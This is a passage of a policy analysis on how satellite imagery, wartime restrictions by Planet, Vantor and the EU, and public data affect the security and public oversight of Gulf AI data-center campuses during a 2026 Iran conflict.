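A government with its own satellite needs much less help from a public database. The Revolutionary Guard bought a Chinese-built imaging satellite in September 2024, according to leaked Iranian documents that the Financial Times obtained. Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* reports that commanders used it to watch American bases, including one in Saudi Arabia. The United States later sanctioned the Chinese company that operated the satellite, though China's foreign ministry denied that Chinese commercial satellites had helped with Iranian strikes.

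Iran may have had other suppliers of satellite images. SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) points to Russia. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher specializing in open satellite data, says in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) that Iran can get the images it wants from Chinese satellites whatever American companies do.

The course of the war supports Ballinger. The strikes on Amazon came before any of the new wartime restrictions on American satellite images, and Iran kept hitting military sites after the restrictions took effect. It struck a radar facility in Bahrain on June 11, about two months after Planet Labs, a large American satellite company, began withholding images of the region indefinitely. International Business Times' *Iran Hit US Radars First, Then Hangars and Troop Housing* cites a Wall Street Journal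 investigation that found 274 damaged structures at 24 installations in the first six months, and signs that Iran's targeting was improving. The restrictions clearly did not stop Iran from finding targets. They may still have prevented some strikes, but nobody outside Iran's military could count them.

Hiding a gigawatt campus is unrealistic. The original plan for the Abu Dhabi campus covered 26 square kilometers, or about 260,000 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. Zanon reports that at full capacity it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Thousands of workers, suppliers and utility staff would have to know where it was.

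A defense that depends on keeping the location secret is therefore weak. The changes Reuters describes seem to reflect this, since air defenses and stronger buildings are useful even if the enemy knows the location. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Gulf, called such hardening "vitally necessary".

Secrecy still helps, because even a well-defended site is safer if an attacker doesn't know how it works inside. The UAE's new plan could also make secrecy more practical. If the UAE spread the remaining 4 GW evenly over 20 sites, each would have 200 MW, still large enough for analysts to recognize. With 80 sites, each would have 50 MW, the lower limit of the Federation of American Scientists' method, but few governments would want to pay for 80 sets of substations and cooling plants just to make their data centers harder to find.

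### Groups without satellites, and plans of the interior

A small armed group has no satellite of its own and few people to interpret images, so published work saves it a larger share of the effort. It might also get images from a powerful supplier. In 2025, the United States accused a Chinese company of providing images that helped the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, target American warships. Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* found that the European Union then appeared to limit free images of the area, and quoted an expert who thought the gaps might be meant to prevent similar attacks.

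The case for limiting satellite images is much stronger for ships than for buildings. A group needs recent images to attack a ship, but it could find a data center using an old image, a road sign or a zoning hearing notice. Withholding the outline of an American campus would therefore do little to stop a local saboteur, who can drive past the site, but residents would find it harder to check how close the buildings and generators are to their homes.

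Once the roof is on, neither a passing saboteur nor an ordinary satellite can see a data center's interior layout, although a state that took a sharp image at the right moment during construction might have a rough idea of it. A detailed plan would help a small group more than a state. Residents would gain very little from it, because they can judge noise, water use and air pollution without knowing where the server rooms or security doors are.

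A site plan in a permit file can fall between these two cases. The building outlines and the number of generators matter to the neighbors and are visible from above. Notes on how the equipment connects or which parts have a backup would help an attacker more. An agency can black out just those notes, though that takes staff time.

### What publishers and operators choose to withhold

Publishers of campus data mostly emphasize the benefits of openness. Epoch AI says it created its database to help the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand construction whose true scale had been unclear. The Federation of American Scientists values satellite images as independent verification because companies' announcements and permits aren't reliable enough on their own. Both arguments depend on a campus's outline, opening date and power capacity, but neither requires a plan of its interior.

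Operators tend to focus on protecting information about the inside of their sites. Microsoft has given up NDAs but still wants detailed designs and security controls withheld. G42 told Reuters that it was reviewing security but would not elaborate. The federal rules on grid information similarly distinguish engineering details from general location.

Image sellers think more about who is in the picture and who is buying it. In March, Vantor said it might limit who could order new images or buy existing ones of places where American and allied forces were operating or that adversaries were actively targeting. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, Vantor did not delay the images it gives to journalists, but it has never given them images of those forces. Such a policy could restrict images of a data center because it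 is beside an air base.

Security researchers disagree more about withholding satellite images of whole regions than about interior plans. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that studies space security, told Space.com that withholding images of the war seemed to affect the American public's understanding more than the battlefield. She also thought it was the first time a company had restricted images of such a large region.

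### Who can restrict commercial images

American companies need a government license to operate imaging satellites. US law allows restrictions on them for national security or foreign policy reasons, according to Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026). The companies can also set stricter rules. In 2026, restrictions on images of the Gulf began as company policy and later continued in response to government requests.

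| Date in 2026 | What changed | Basis the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Planet delays new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours | Safety of allied personnel and civilians |
| Around March 11 | Planet extends the delay to two weeks and adds Iran; Vantor confirms controls on parts of the region | Each company's own decision |
| April 4 | Planet withholds new images indefinitely, with case-by-case exceptions | US government request |
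| By November | Planet's limits also cover Gaza and southern Lebanon | US government request |

TRT World's *Leading satellite firm holds Gulf states images for 96 hours* notes that Planet didn't say whether officials had asked for the first delay. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that in April the company said the government had asked every image provider to withhold pictures of the conflict region. The announcement came a day after the Stargate video, but the video probably wasn't the cause, because the new policy extended an existing one and applied retroactively from March 9.

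Kurdistan24 suggests that Planet was following a directive under its license. But in an e-mail quoted by The Free Press Journal, the company said the government had asked providers to act "voluntarily". The difference matters legally because a company can refuse a request, but it may be small in practice, since few companies would want to annoy a major customer. American defense and intelligence agencies provide up to 59% of some operators' revenue, according to *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), a Russian-language summary of a New York Times investigation.

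SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East images. By November the company had either resumed limiting them or never fully stopped. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reports that the affected areas included Gaza and southern Lebanon, where researchers use the images to assess harm to civilians. According to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), the House Intelligence Committee has asked for a new plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts.

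The government's stated concern, that Iran could use the images to find American troops, is reasonable. But the images had also embarrassed the government. Columbia Journalism Review (2026) reports that CNN published a picture of a smoking operations center in Kuwait, where a drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon gave details of the strike. Other outlets used images to show that the United States had probably bombed an Iranian school, killing 175 people. A blackout of the whole region both protects troops and hides mistakes, and outsiders can't tell which purpose withholding a particular image serves.

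European governments can limit the free alternative, Sentinel images. Malagis (2026) reports that in July the European Union ordered a 24-hour delay for images of a small part of the Gulf of Oman. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) says the EU acted at the request of the United States and later withdrew the published decision. On November 5 the European Commission confirmed that it was restricting some images, after Bellingcat had found delays of about a day for Gaza and several other areas. A day's delay can hold up an investigation of an airstrike, but it has almost no effect on tracking a building that takes 18 months to finish.

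An indefinite hold on sharp images is a much bigger problem for people who track AI campuses. Planet's restricted zone included all the Gulf states, so it covered both Abu Dhabi and Ajman. Because so few permits are public there, analysts would have to rely mainly on Sentinel-2, whose images aren't sharp enough to estimate power from cooling equipment. Newsrooms have turned to European and Asian sellers, and analysts may be able to do the same if the price and quality are acceptable.

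The same dependence could undermine plans to verify international AI agreements with commercial satellite images. The American government would be a party to any important agreement, and it has already gotten American companies to stop selling images of an entire region. Other countries would want their own satellites, or at least a supplier that Washington couldn't influence.
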